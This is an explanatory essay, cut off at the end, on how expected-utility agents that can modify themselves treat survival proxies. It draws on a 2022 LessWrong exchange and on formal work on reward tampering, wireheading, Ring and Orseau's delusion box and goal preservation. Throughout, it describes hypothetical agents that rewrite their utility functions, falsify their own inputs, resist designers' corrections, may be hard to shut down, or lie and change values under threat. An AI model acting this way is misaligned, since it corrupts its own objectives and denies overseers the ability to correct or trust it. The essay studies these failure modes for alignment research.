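# Self-modification and survival proxies in agents that maximise expected utility

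## The question and where it comes from

A survival proxy is a measurable sign that an agent uses to tell whether it is surviving. For an animal, hunger is one such sign. A machine might use its battery voltage or a checksum, which is a short number computed from its code that changes if the code does. An agent that can alter its own body, sensors or code may break the link between the proxy and its survival. Theorists of rational agents have not settled what such an agent would then do, or what survival would mean for it.

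Suppose a robot values being in working order a year from now. It cannot inspect every part of itself, so it judges its condition by its battery voltage, which is normally 12 volts. If the voltage drops below 11, an alarm goes off; above that, the robot considers itself in working order. The robot can install a better battery that lasts longer and fails less often, but whose normal voltage is 10. Doing so would very likely leave it in better shape next year, but its alarm would sound the whole time. Whether it should switch depends on whether its original goal was working order or a voltage above 11, a distinction that didn't matter with the old battery.

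### Utility and self-modification

The puzzle arises within expected utility theory, the standard account of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how good the agent holds it to be. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

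Here the sum runs over all outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent takes action A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but encumbered in any weather, which has utility 5. Without it, rain has utility 0 and dry weather has utility 10, so the expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. The choice depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. If they were 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, leaving the umbrella at home would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. For an agent that cares about only two outcomes, working and broken, only the order matters, since any two numbers give the same choices as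 long as working gets the larger.

Expected utility theory does not require an agent to value its own survival. A parent may prefer to die rather than let a child die, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that preference as fitting the theory as well as any other. Whether an agent values its survival depends on its utility function.

Self-modification is an action by which an agent changes its own body, sensors, code, beliefs or utility function. In the usual mathematical model, the agent acts on an environment and receives observations from it, but its own workings cannot be changed. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) argue in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that this is unrealistic for any agent that is part of the world it acts on. Their examples include a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code, and a Mars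 rover that runs into a rock, presumably by accident, and damages its computer.

Whether a change counts as *self*-modification also depends on where the agent's boundary is drawn. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, holds that the term can be used only if that boundary is specified. When an outside trainer adjusts a model, the model has not modified itself, though the larger system of model and trainer may have. The robot that changes its own battery has modified itself. If a technician had fitted the same battery overnight, the alarm would sound just the same, but the robot would have had no decision to make.

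### The exchange of June 2022

The question about proxies came up as an aside in an argument about something else. In June 2022 a writer who posts as nostalgebraist asked the users of LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of advanced AI and its risks takes place, why so many of them took it for granted that a very capable AI would have a fixed final goal. Nostalgebraist described the arrangement as a wrapper: an outermost loop holds the goal and decides which of the system's abilities to deploy, and nothing inside the loop can revise the goal. Humans seemed to be a counterexample. They had outstripped the other apes without any such wrapper, and their goals change. A request for three examples drew five, among them people who give up meat out of a concern for animals they once lacked, people who lose their religious faith, and mathematicians, each of whom was once a child who had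 never heard of higher mathematics. (That wider dispute, which nostalgebraist (2022), in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, carried on later the same month, goes well beyond survival.)

A commenter called tailcalled thought these were the wrong examples because they were mostly about values, which do behave strangely. Tailcalled considered homeostasis a more central and much more fixed human goal, and used the word to mean keeping bodily conditions within the range in which a person stays healthily alive, not keeping everything the same. People eat when they are hungry, crave salty food when they are short of salt, and pull a hand off a hot stove. With more foresight, they hold down jobs and find houses to avoid hunger and cold later. Nobody is likely to talk them out of it. Tailcalled then rewrote nostalgebraist's description of the wrapper line by line with homeostasis as the goal, including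 the claim that there is "no way" for anything inside the wrapper to change it.

This went too far. Another comment pointed out that people do starve themselves to death for a cause or choose martyrdom. The original commenter, tailcalled, conceded that "no way" was too strong but maintained that homeostasis withstands disturbance better than most human pursuits. This weaker claim seems right, and the later argument depends only on it.

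Tailcalled had also admitted that homeostasis fits expected utility theory loosely, for two reasons. First, staying alive and healthy is itself a proxy for what natural selection favoured, since a living creature can reproduce and help its kin. Second, a body tracks proxies for its survival rather than survival itself.

Paul K (username PaulK) raised the question in the thread, calling it a slightly tangential thought. Paul K wrote that anyone who treats survival as expected-utility maximisation has to face some odd questions, starting with what happens if "my proxies for survival change because I self-modified". This question rests on another, which is how to locate the "me" whose survival is at stake when there might be several copies of the agent, or the agent might overlap with other beings.

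Tailcalled replied that in the evolutionary case such changes are out of distribution, so evolution has not made creatures robust to them. Out of distribution means unlike the conditions under which natural selection shaped a trait or training shaped a system. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses the 

example of an animal that spits out a bitter berry on taste alone, before any poison can act, to illustrate how sensation helps an animal avoid a danger to its life. The same example illustrates tailcalled's point. Bitterness could become a warning because, over many generations, animals with roughly the same tongue met roughly the same plants. No ancestor of the animal ever rewired its tongue, so selection could not favour a rule for what to eat afterwards.

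This is a good explanation of why people and animals are unprepared, but it is narrower than Paul K's question. It leaves open what a creature with a rewired tongue *should* treat as a sign of poison. It is also limited, as tailcalled said, to the evolutionary case, whereas the robot with the new battery has a designer.

### Two readings of a proxy

Tailcalled's remark about proxies can be read in two ways, and Paul K's question has a different answer on each. Tailcalled wrote that, strictly speaking, people maintain homeostasis by way of proxies, so in a sense the proxies are what they optimise. On the first reading, proxy as goal, the agent maximises the value of the proxy itself. On the second, proxy as evidence, the agent values survival and uses the proxy only to estimate it when working out its expected utility. Both readings predict nearly the same behaviour as long as the agent stays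 as it is and in its usual surroundings, so watching someone eat when hungry will not show which reading is true of them.

The new battery distinguishes a robot that values staying in working order from one that values keeping its voltage above 11. Suppose the robot has a 0.80 chance of being in working order in a year with the old battery and a 0.95 chance with the new one. With the old battery, the voltage stays above 11 exactly when the robot works, and with the new one it never rises above 11. These numbers are invented, but any others in the same order would give the same result.

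| What the robot's utility function counts | Keep the old battery | Fit the new battery |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy as evidence: 1 if it works in a year, 0 if not | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Proxy as goal: 1 if the voltage is above 11 in a year, 0 if not | 0.80 | 0 |

The robot fits the battery if it treats voltage as evidence of its chance of working. If its goal is voltage itself, it correctly refuses the battery, even though fitting it would give it a better chance of working, because working is not what it maximises.

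Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives an everyday example of using a proxy as evidence. Hibbard's dogs are out of sight. Hibbard believes they are in the kitchen and, hearing nothing, that they are resting, and so judges them reasonably happy. This judgement comes from a mental model of the house built from past observations. A film on television changes what Hibbard sees that evening but not what Hibbard believes about the dogs. Hibbard proposes building artificial agents that work the same way, first inferring a model of the world from their actions and observations and then computing utility from that model. Hibbard acknowledges the drawback that the designer has to describe in advance what the agent should care about, and the agent has to find something in its learned model that matches the description. A robot built this way needs a model that contains something matching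 the description "in working order".

Nor does treating the voltage as evidence protect the robot by itself. It must also know that the evidence now means something different. Say the robot starts out 90% confident that it is sound. With the old battery, a sound robot shows less than 11 volts 2% of the time and a failing one 90% of the time. The robot fits the new battery, reads 10 volts, and applies the old rule. By Bayes' theorem its confidence that it is sound falls to

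(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.018 / 0.108 ≈ 0.17

and it concludes that it is probably dying. It might well tear the new battery out again. A robot that understood the change would see that both sound and failing robots now read below 11, so that the reading carries no news; it would stay at 90% and look for a new alarm level, perhaps 9 volts.

The same fault can occur inside the agent's beliefs. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) study agents whose reward depends on their beliefs about the world and whose observations serve only to keep those beliefs accurate. This is the closest formal counterpart of using a proxy as evidence. One version of such an agent's predictive model might record 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version might record it as (0.1, 0.9).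 A reward function that still reads the pair in the old order would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing outside the agent had changed. So a self-modifying agent that values survival itself has to keep its reward function matched to the way it records beliefs, in addition to accounting for changes to its sensors.

### What a self-modification can change

A self-modification can alter the sign, the utility function, or the thing whose survival is at stake. "My proxies change" can describe any of these changes, and much depends on which one has happened.

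Fitting the battery improves the robot's condition and leaves its utility function unchanged, but the voltage no longer indicates the robot's health as it did before. Here the link between the sign and the robot's health breaks as a side effect of a useful repair. Such a link can also break to the agent's advantage. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

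The utility function is a separate target for modification. In their 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent whose task is to win at chess through a text interface. It discovers that the interface will accept a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens, after which it has no reason to play well. They distinguish this from tampering with the chess program so that it reports high reward without any wins, which leaves the utility function unchanged. Their proof that a certain kind of agent will not reset its utility function does not cover this tampering, so an agent can be safe against one problem and still vulnerable to the other.

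Telling these two apart in the robot takes some care. Its code contains the number 11. If the voltage is evidence, changing that number to 9 recalibrates an instrument. If the goal is a voltage above 11, the same edit rewrites the utility function. If the goal is a silent alarm, lowering the threshold achieves it, as does cutting the wire to the bell. Classifying the edit therefore requires first deciding what the number was for. Koch makes a similar distinction between the rules a system follows and the criterion by which it judges changes to them, and finds no uncontroversial example of a current AI system that revises its own criterion.

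It also matters what is supposed to survive. Suppose the robot copies its software into a new body and scraps the old one. The voltage reads 12 and the utility function is unchanged, giving 1 if "this robot" is in working order, but it is unclear which machine "this robot" refers to. The successor is the system that exists after a self-modification or copying, whether or not it is the same agent. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026), a paper on identity and self-modification, requires some structure to go unmodified for the result to count as a changed version of the same system. Its precedent is John von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton, a theoretical machine that builds copies of itself from a description it does not rewrite in the process. A robot with a new battery easily meets the paper's condition, but one that replaces its body, code and utility function may not. Koch leaves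 open which features would have to last.

There are five competing views of what happens to an agent that can make such changes. The first is that the agent will protect its standard of survival, because it judges every proposed change by its current utility function. The second is that it will falsify its survival proxies. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes one way to do this, a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own inputs as it likes. The third, which tailcalled draws from evolution, is that survival proxies fail outside the conditions that shaped them. The fourth, suggested by Paul K's second question, is that survival is undefined until someone defines the self. The fifth, which is closest to nostalgebraist's view, is that the standard of survival need not stay fixed, since an agent may come to revise it much as people revise their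 goals.

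## The view that the agent will protect its standard of survival

An agent that judges every change to itself by its current utility function has a good reason to leave that function alone. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, argued that a change to a system's own software or hardware affects everything the system does afterwards. More efficient algorithms will improve its later performance, but a subtle change to its goals may make it do badly from then on by its present standards. A capable system will therefore study itself closely before it changes anything. It will also work out exactly what its goals are, because its future versions will want to make changes too, and those changes should serve the goals it has now.

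Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to want to burn them, it would stop collecting books and start destroying them. A book-loving agent that foresees this will not let the arsonist persuade it. More generally, an agent is most likely to get what it values now if its successor still values the same thing.

All this assumes that the agent has a utility function to protect, which Omohundro also defends. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off, and anyone who notices can take their money. An agent that maximises expected utility cannot have circular preferences like these. Competition and natural selection remove such weaknesses only when a rival is already exploiting them, whereas a system that can inspect its own design could look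 for all of them in advance. If so, the robot has an advantage over the animal with the rewired tongue, because it can prepare for a change that none of its predecessors went through.

In Omohundro's argument, survival is only a means to an agent's other goals. A chess robot need not care about existing to resist being switched off, because it cannot play chess when it is off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out a gap in this argument, which is that an agent may have several goals, and something that helps with one may not help with the whole set once the agent has weighed them against each other. This gap does not affect the robot with the battery, whose only goal is to be in working order, but it would matter if the robot also wanted to rescue people from burning buildings.

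On this view, the agent protects its utility function, and it protects a proxy only if the proxy is part of that function. Omohundro's chess robot keeps a register of the games it has won. If its utility function is the number in the register, it will raise the number directly and stop playing, like the rats that pressed a button wired to their pleasure centres and refused food. If the utility function counts actual games won, raising the number does not increase its utility. The two readings of the voltage proxy differ in the same way.

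### The formal version

Everitt and colleagues turned this argument into theorems and found that it holds only if the agent foresees how a modification will affect its later behaviour and judges the result by its present utility function.

In the model, every action has two parts. One part acts on the world, for instance by moving a chess piece. The other selects the agent's policy for the next step. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. In a variant, the agent instead selects its next utility function, which determines its new policy. An agent that selects its current policy or utility function is not modifying itself. The agent can make any modification at any step. This overstates what a real system can do, but the exaggeration is harmless because an agent that doesn't change itself for the worse when it has every opportunity won't do so when it has fewer.

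Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model. A program that improves with practice follows a single policy throughout, because the policy specifies how its choices depend on its experience. So if the robot's original program adjusts the alarm level based on past readings, the robot is still following its policy. It modifies itself if it overwrites that program.

Three kinds of agent differ in how they calculate the value of an action. Let u_t be the utility function that the agent has at the present step t, and u_(k+1) the one it will have just after step k. Let h_k be the record of outward actions and observations up to step k, leaving out any self-modifications. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. The value Q of an action a is then:

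Hedonistic agent: Q(a) = E_ig [ Σ γ^(k−t) × u_(k+1)(h_k) ]

Ignorant agent: Q(a) = E_ig [ Σ γ^(k−t) × u_t(h_k) ]

Realistic agent: Q(a) = E_re [ Σ γ^(k−t) × u_t(h_k) ]

The sums run over every step k from t onwards. E_re averages over the futures the agent should expect, in which each modification takes effect and the new policy chooses the actions that follow. E_ig averages over futures in which the agent's present policy keeps choosing every action, even if the agent has installed a different one.

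The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function but mispredicts its own behaviour. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts its behaviour correctly. Everitt and colleagues expect designers who overlook self-modification to build a hedonistic or ignorant agent by mistake.

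Theorem 14 shows that rewriting the utility function is always an optimal choice for the hedonistic agent. The proof uses a modification that replaces the utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. Scored by that function, every future step is worth 1, so the total is 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. No step can be worth more than 1, so no other course of action can score higher. The theorem holds even for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its later behaviour. Such an agent knows that it will stop playing good chess, but by then chess will no longer affect its score.

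It is less clear what the agent does next. In the worst case Everitt and colleagues consider, it cares only about surviving to go on enjoying its perfect score, and it could be hard to stop. Alternatively, it might not care whether anyone shuts it down. They leave open which would happen and when. A hedonistic agent might thus discard every goal its designers gave it and care only about survival.

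The ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself (Theorem 15). It predicts its future as though its present policy will keep choosing its actions, and the modification changes neither its utilities nor its beliefs about the world. Two policies that differ only in which successor they install at one step therefore have the same predicted future and the same value. The agent has no reason to seek or avoid damage to its own circuits. Agents are typically ignorant in this way when their designers pictured them as outside the world they act on.

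Theorem 16 shows that the realistic agent makes only modifications that do no harm by its original utility function. The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent started with an optimal policy and still acts optimally by the original utility function at step t. Suppose it is then considering a successor that would act worse than the original policy after some possible observation. Every observation has a probability above zero in the model, so even one bad response makes installing that successor strictly worse in expected utility than keeping the original policy. An agent that still acts optimally will not install it. Whatever policy the agent has at step t + 1 will therefore act optimally too, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

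If the chess program that could set its own utility to 1 were realistic, it would decline to do so because its future self would win fewer games. It might still adopt a faster version of its code that plays just as well. The theorem covers only the situations the agent actually reaches, so a successor could have terrible plans for positions that never come up. Hibbard had earlier proved that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. The newer result is stronger because it rules out harmful modifications under every optimal policy.

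Everitt and colleagues admit that it is nearly a tautology that realistic agents perform well by their original utility function, since they maximise it by definition. The comparison with the other two agents is more informative, because those agents also maximise an expected sum of utilities but can still ruin themselves.

### Four options for the robot

These agents can differ widely, as the robot example shows. The robot now decides separately whether to fit the new battery and how to set its alarm. If it fits the battery but leaves the alarm level at 11 volts, the alarm never stops, and the robot wears itself out with unnecessary repairs. If it resets the alarm to suit the new battery, the alarm again sounds only when something is wrong. It could also keep the old battery and set the alarm to always read "alive", but then it would miss real faults.

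The chances below are invented. They are for surviving one year, and there is no discounting. The realistic robot that values survival predicts correctly, so its scores are also the true chances.

| Robot | Keep the old battery | New battery, old alarm | New battery, reset alarm | Old battery, alarm fixed at "alive" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic, values survival | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.50 | Reset alarm |
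| Hedonistic, scores by the alarm it will then have | 0.80 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 | Fixed alarm |
| Ignorant, values survival | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | Either option with the new battery |
| Realistic, values a voltage above 11 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | Old battery |

The realistic robot that values survival makes the best choice. It changes its body and its alarm but keeps its standard of being in working order at the end of the year.

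For the hedonistic robot, the alarm serves as the utility function. An alarm that always reports "alive" guarantees a score of 1, so the robot makes it do that, which leaves the robot with a real chance of survival of 0.50, the lowest of the four. A realistic robot whose goal was a silent alarm would also fix the alarm, but it would do so by tampering with an input, which Theorem 16 does not rule out.

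The ignorant robot knows that the new battery is better. It doesn't take into account that an alarm at the wrong level will change how it behaves, so it scores both options with the new battery at 0.95. If it tosses a coin to choose between them, its true chance of surviving is (0.60 + 0.95) / 2, or 0.775, which is slightly worse than if it had kept the old battery.

The robot that values the voltage itself still refuses the new battery, and it guards its utility function as the theorem predicts. If its designers had meant the voltage only as a sign of health and tried to correct the error, it would resist them. Everitt and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of realistic agents. They also note that where learning about values works by changing the utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. A robot that began with a rough idea of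 what working order consists of would then try to keep it.

So goal preservation, even when it works perfectly, keeps the robot alive only if its utility function was about survival to begin with.

### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 16 rests on Assumption 8, which suits a chess program better than a robot that values its own survival. The assumption requires that neither the agent's utility functions nor its beliefs depend on its self-modifications. Two histories with the same outward actions and observations must get the same utility and the same predictions about what comes next, whatever the agent has done to itself. Everitt and colleagues see an advantage in the utility requirement, since designers then don't have to add a penalty for self-modification that might also deter useful changes. They describe the belief requirement as mainly technical, and as reasonable if the agent's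 internals have some integrity.

A utility function for an agent's own survival, based on its sensor readings, violates both halves of the assumption. A failing robot with its alarm fixed at "alive" can have the same readings as a sound robot with a normal alarm, and for a while it may behave the same way outwardly. A utility function for survival has to give the two different values, but one that satisfies the assumption cannot, because the robots differ only in a self-modification. The half about beliefs fails as soon as the robot fits the new battery, since a sound robot should then expect to read 10 volts, not 12.

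Part of the result holds without the assumption. By definition, a realistic agent picks the option with the highest expected utility by its present utility function. It can always leave itself unchanged, so it will never make a change that it expects to be worse, by that function, than no change. But self-modification can now benefit the agent. In the original model, a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy cannot gain anything by modifying itself, whereas the robot raises its chance of surviving from 0.80 to 0.95.

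The full theorem can still hold for changes to the body and the sensors if they are modelled as actions on the world instead of self-modifications. Observations and utility may both depend on such actions. Fitting a battery can therefore count as an outward action, like moving a chess piece, and only edits to the policy or the utility function remain as self-modifications. A designer could then write a utility function that treats 12 volts as healthy before the battery change and 10 volts after it. If neither the observations nor the utility depends on the remaining edits, the proof works as before, and the robot keeps its standard of survival from one body to the next.

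This solution works only if the designer anticipates the battery change and specifies how it affects the readings. Under the theorem, the robot keeps whatever rule the designer wrote, so a rule that doesn't account for a new battery will still treat 10 volts as failure. The robot must also know what each modification will do, which the model assumes.

Moving the battery into the world does not help if the utility function refers to the agent's own code. Suppose the robot counts as surviving only while it runs exactly the code it started with. Changing the alarm level from 11 to 9 alters the code, so by this standard the robot does not survive the repair. It assigns a utility of 0 to installing the new battery and resetting the alarm, so it keeps the old battery. It protects its standard of survival but forgoes a repair that would have kept it running.

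The rescue also fails if other agents can read the robot's code and treat the robot differently as a result. The proof of Theorem 16 compares installing a worse successor with keeping the original policy, and assumes that the two options differ in no other way. If another agent rewards the robot for having the worse policy, installing the worse successor can be the better choice.

Omohundro had already named exceptions of both sorts, which arise because a utility function is physically stored in the world. A utility function might reward the agent for storing a utility function that always equals zero. The function might take up so much memory that the agent does better by deleting parts it expects never to use. Or the agent might add a desire for revenge and show this to its enemies to deter them. Omohundro thought the first two unlikely in practice and the third, which he credited to Carl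 Shulman, more interesting.

### When the utility function recommends its own replacement

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) starts from Shulman's case. Miller and colleagues argue that a clever enough AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with intelligence as broad as a person's) would often have reason to change its goals. They are arguing against the strong orthogonality thesis, which holds that in any environment, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

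They give three conditions that will usually hold when an AGI changes its utility function. The AGI expects the change to make it do better as measured by its old utility function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

Miller and colleagues argue that an agent can sometimes do better by its current utility function if it gives that function up. They imagine a villain with a gun and a scanner that reads utility functions, who will shoot the victim unless the victim's function changes. One objection is that an agent could adopt any higher-scoring behaviour and keep its function. In this case, the higher-scoring behaviour includes changing the function, because the scanner would detect a victim who only pretended to change.

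A robot that values only its own survival could face the same choice. Suppose a workshop checks robots' code and services only those that put their owner's orders above their own survival. Without servicing, the robot has a 0.80 chance of surviving the year. With servicing, the chance is 0.97 unless the owner orders the robot to scrap itself, which happens one time in ten, so the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.97, or about 0.87. (These numbers are also invented.) The robot should therefore stop putting its survival first, because doing so makes it more likely to survive. If the order to scrap itself does come, the robot will obey, although its original utility function favours refusing. Its later policy is therefore not optimal by the original function, a result Theorem 16 would have ruled out, but its decision to change was still correct.

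Many of Miller and colleagues' cases are about trust. An AGI promises Alice a reward if she plays Nice rather than Mean. Once she has played Nice, the AGI gains nothing by giving her the reward. Alice can foresee this, so she plays Mean. The AGI would do better if it could visibly give itself a strong dislike of breaking its word. If everyone knows that it could make this change, refusing looks suspicious, much as it would to decline a truth spell before a first date if people could cast one on themselves.

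Complete honesty can be a disadvantage, though. Suppose the AGI is defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If it cannot lie, it will tell the attacker when the castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak, and will destroy it half the time. If the AGI can lie, the attacker learns nothing from what it says and only raids the fields. The AGI may prefer a certain raid to a 50% chance of losing the castle.

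Blackmail gives the agent another reason to change its values, since nobody threatens an agent that would hate giving in more than suffering the harm. In another case, an agent that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips expects to meet enemies, so it publicly makes itself detest green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which increases the total number of paperclips.

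A series of such changes can end badly even if the agent had good reason for each one. In one of Miller and colleagues' stories, an AGI that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks form an alliance, and each gives half its weight to the other's goal. A third, powerful AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its utility function. They agree because, under the utility function they now share, the extra thumbtacks are worth the loss of every paperclip. The first AGI therefore ends up wanting to get rid of paperclips. It could have prevented this if, when it made the first change, it had also given itself a strong aversion to any later change that was worse by its original utility function.

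The same could happen to the serviced robot. It no longer puts survival first, so it will have no objection if its owner orders it to delete its remaining concern for survival.

Miller and colleagues do not expect every AGI to behave like this. An AGI far more powerful than any other agent would not need to care what others thought of it, and would probably keep its utility function. Fierce competition among equals, however, might push AGIs to give up nearly all of their original goals in favour of a utility function that helps them survive. That function need not value survival. The robot in the workshop, for example, is more likely to last the year because it has stopped putting survival first.

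Proponents of this view see no exception in an AGI that seizes the memory unit recording its progress and raises the number. They reason that an agent judges a change to its goal by its old goal, so an AGI that prefers the number must have had the number as its goal all along, and its designers were wrong about what they had built. This argument treats the proxy as the agent's goal, which fits the robot that values a voltage above 11. It does not fit a hedonistic agent, which judges the change by the utility function it is about to have and could have cared about chess until it made the change.

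### Whether dropping a goal is irrational

Some philosophers also dispute the idea that a rational agent must apply its old goal to the decision. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) distinguishes means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Arguments like Omohundro's should apply to agents with any goal, however pointless, so they can rely only on means-rationality. But Southan and colleagues argue that an agent that drops a goal does not fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

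One of their examples is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. There is no cake on Monday. She gives up the goal that night and turns down a slice on Tuesday, so she never passes up cake while she has the goal. Similarly, a robot could stop valuing its own working order on Monday and ignore a leaking battery on Tuesday.

In online discussion of the paper, several readers argued that Ronya made her mistake on Monday, when she decided to give up her goal. Keeping the goal was a means to achieving it, since she was not going to eat the cake without it. By deciding to give it up, she therefore failed to take a means to a goal she still had.

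The paper anticipates this objection. It accepts that getting rid of something you will need for your goal is normally irrational, but makes an exception when what you get rid of is the goal itself. By the time anything goes wrong, you no longer have that goal, so you are not failing at it. One critic responded that means-rationality is about taking the means, not about whether and when you eventually fail.

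The critic seems to be right. The difficulty is clear in the case of a robot that wants to be in working order next year but walks off a roof. After the fall it has no goals, so it never has a goal and fails at it at the same time. Southan and colleagues make an exception only for giving up a goal, but their reason for the exception would also excuse the robot. If the robot made a mistake, it did so on the roof, while it still wanted to survive, and the same applies to Ronya on Monday night.

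Another objection was that the argument works only for very short-sighted agents. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist right now will take whatever action makes the most paperclips, even if the action also rewrites its goal. If it instead wants as many as possible to exist *eventually*, it will refuse to have its goal rewritten, because it would then stop making paperclips. The authors answered that short-sightedness is irrelevant because they were not predicting what any agent would do. They accept that an agent is usually more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps it, and that keeping it can be rational. They deny only that dropping the goal is irrational.

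On that reading, their conclusion is compatible with Theorem 16. Whether or not dropping its standard of survival counts as irrational, a realistic robot will keep it because it scores every option by that standard. The dispute matters more for Omohundro's broader claim that almost every sufficiently powerful system will come to protect its utility function. Supporting that claim requires a reason to expect such systems to be realistic and not hedonistic, and neither the theorem nor the example of the book-loving agent provides one.

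One reader in the discussion suggested a possible reason for this view. People mostly judge the future by their current values, today's AI systems seem to do so to some extent, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. The author who replied found this plausible but pointed out that it is a narrower argument, which would not apply to a superintelligence radically different from both people and today's AI systems.

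## The view that the agent will falsify its survival proxies

An agent that maximises a reading can raise it without improving what the reading measures. A robot whose goal is a voltage above 11 could rewire its meter to show 12 and never recharge its battery. Ring and Orseau argued that most kinds of agent would do something like this if they could. They also argued, for a simplified case, that a reward-seeking agent that had faked its rewards would act as if it cared only about staying intact.

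Their agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives more weight to the shorter ones. It drops the programs that its experience contradicts, then takes the action with the highest expected reward according to those that remain. The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that arrives with each observation. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but theorists can use it to work out what an agent would do if nothing limited its reasoning.

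### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the world into an inner environment and a delusion box, through which all the agent's observations pass. At each step, the agent sends an action to the inner environment and a program to the box. The program initially passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other, including one that always reports a reward of 1. The box stands for any control an agent has over its own inputs, such as access to the hardware that issues its reward.

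The agent may not be sure that the box exists. Let P(DB) be the probability it assigns to this, and let r be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Ring and Orseau compare a low estimate of the value of using the box with a high estimate of the value of not using it:

Using the box: at least P(DB) × 1

Not using the box: at most P(DB) × r + (1 − P(DB)) × 1

The low estimate assumes that the agent gets nothing if there turns out to be no box. The high estimate assumes that without a box the agent would have got a perfect reward. Using the box is certainly better once the low estimate exceeds the high one:

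P(DB) > P(DB) × r + 1 − P(DB)

P(DB) × (2 − r) > 1

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box will use it once P(DB) is above 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If it expects 0.9, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. An agent that expects more reward without the box needs to be surer that the box exists, but it never needs to be certain. Both estimates are unfavourable to the box, so the agent may start using it well below these thresholds. If the agent lost no reward by trying a box that didn't exist, any probability above zero would be enough.

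Agents with other goals also use the box. One of Ring and Orseau's agents tries to make a specific series of observations as soon as possible, and the value of success halves with every step it takes. If success takes ten steps in the inner environment but the box can fake the observations in four, the agent will use the box if P(DB) is above 2^(4−10), or about 1.6%. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly will program the box to produce predictable ones.

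The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge, because it can learn little from a program it wrote itself. Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) limits this exception to cases where the box cannot produce truly random observations and the agent cannot predict the environment.

These agents change the inputs to their utility functions, which Theorem 16 does not rule out. Unlike the hedonistic agent, they do not change the functions themselves.

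Simulations have produced the same behaviour on a small scale. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, puts an approximate version of AIXI on a grid where one tile lets the agent set its own reward signal to about 10^16. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) added tiles that alter the reward function or the agent's observations. On grids from 7 to 20 squares wide, agents that planned far enough ahead consistently used these tiles, while weaker planners sometimes missed them. This is only modest evidence, since the programmers supplied the tiles and made them very rewarding. The simulations show that a limited planner can find such an opportunity, but not how often a real robot would have one.

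### An agent that values only its original code

So far, these agents have risked nothing by deluding themselves, because they could not die. Ring and Orseau next put the agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read and change it. An outside device runs whatever code it finds there. The agent's action now also includes the code it proposes to run next, and the environment returns the code that will actually run.

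In this setting they define the survival agent, whose utility is 1 at every step when its code is identical to its original code and 0 at every other step. It tries to maximise its total utility over a fixed number of steps ahead.

The survival agent has little reason to falsify its survival proxies, because its utility depends on the code that the environment returns, which does not pass through the delusion box. Ring and Orseau expect it to leave the box alone, except in unusual environments that modify agents for not using it. A real robot would not have such a reliable report of its own code. It would have to check its memory with a routine such as a checksum, and a fault in that routine could make altered code look original.

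According to Statement 5 in the paper, the survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. Suppose one action is harmless and another deletes the agent's code for one step, after which the environment restores it. Once the agent is confident enough of this pattern, it will never try the harmful action again, so it will not find out if that action later becomes safe. A robot that briefly lost its program at a faulty charging dock might avoid it for good, even after a technician had repaired the dock. Such caution can also make the agent less safe, because exploring might have taught it how to avoid other dangers.

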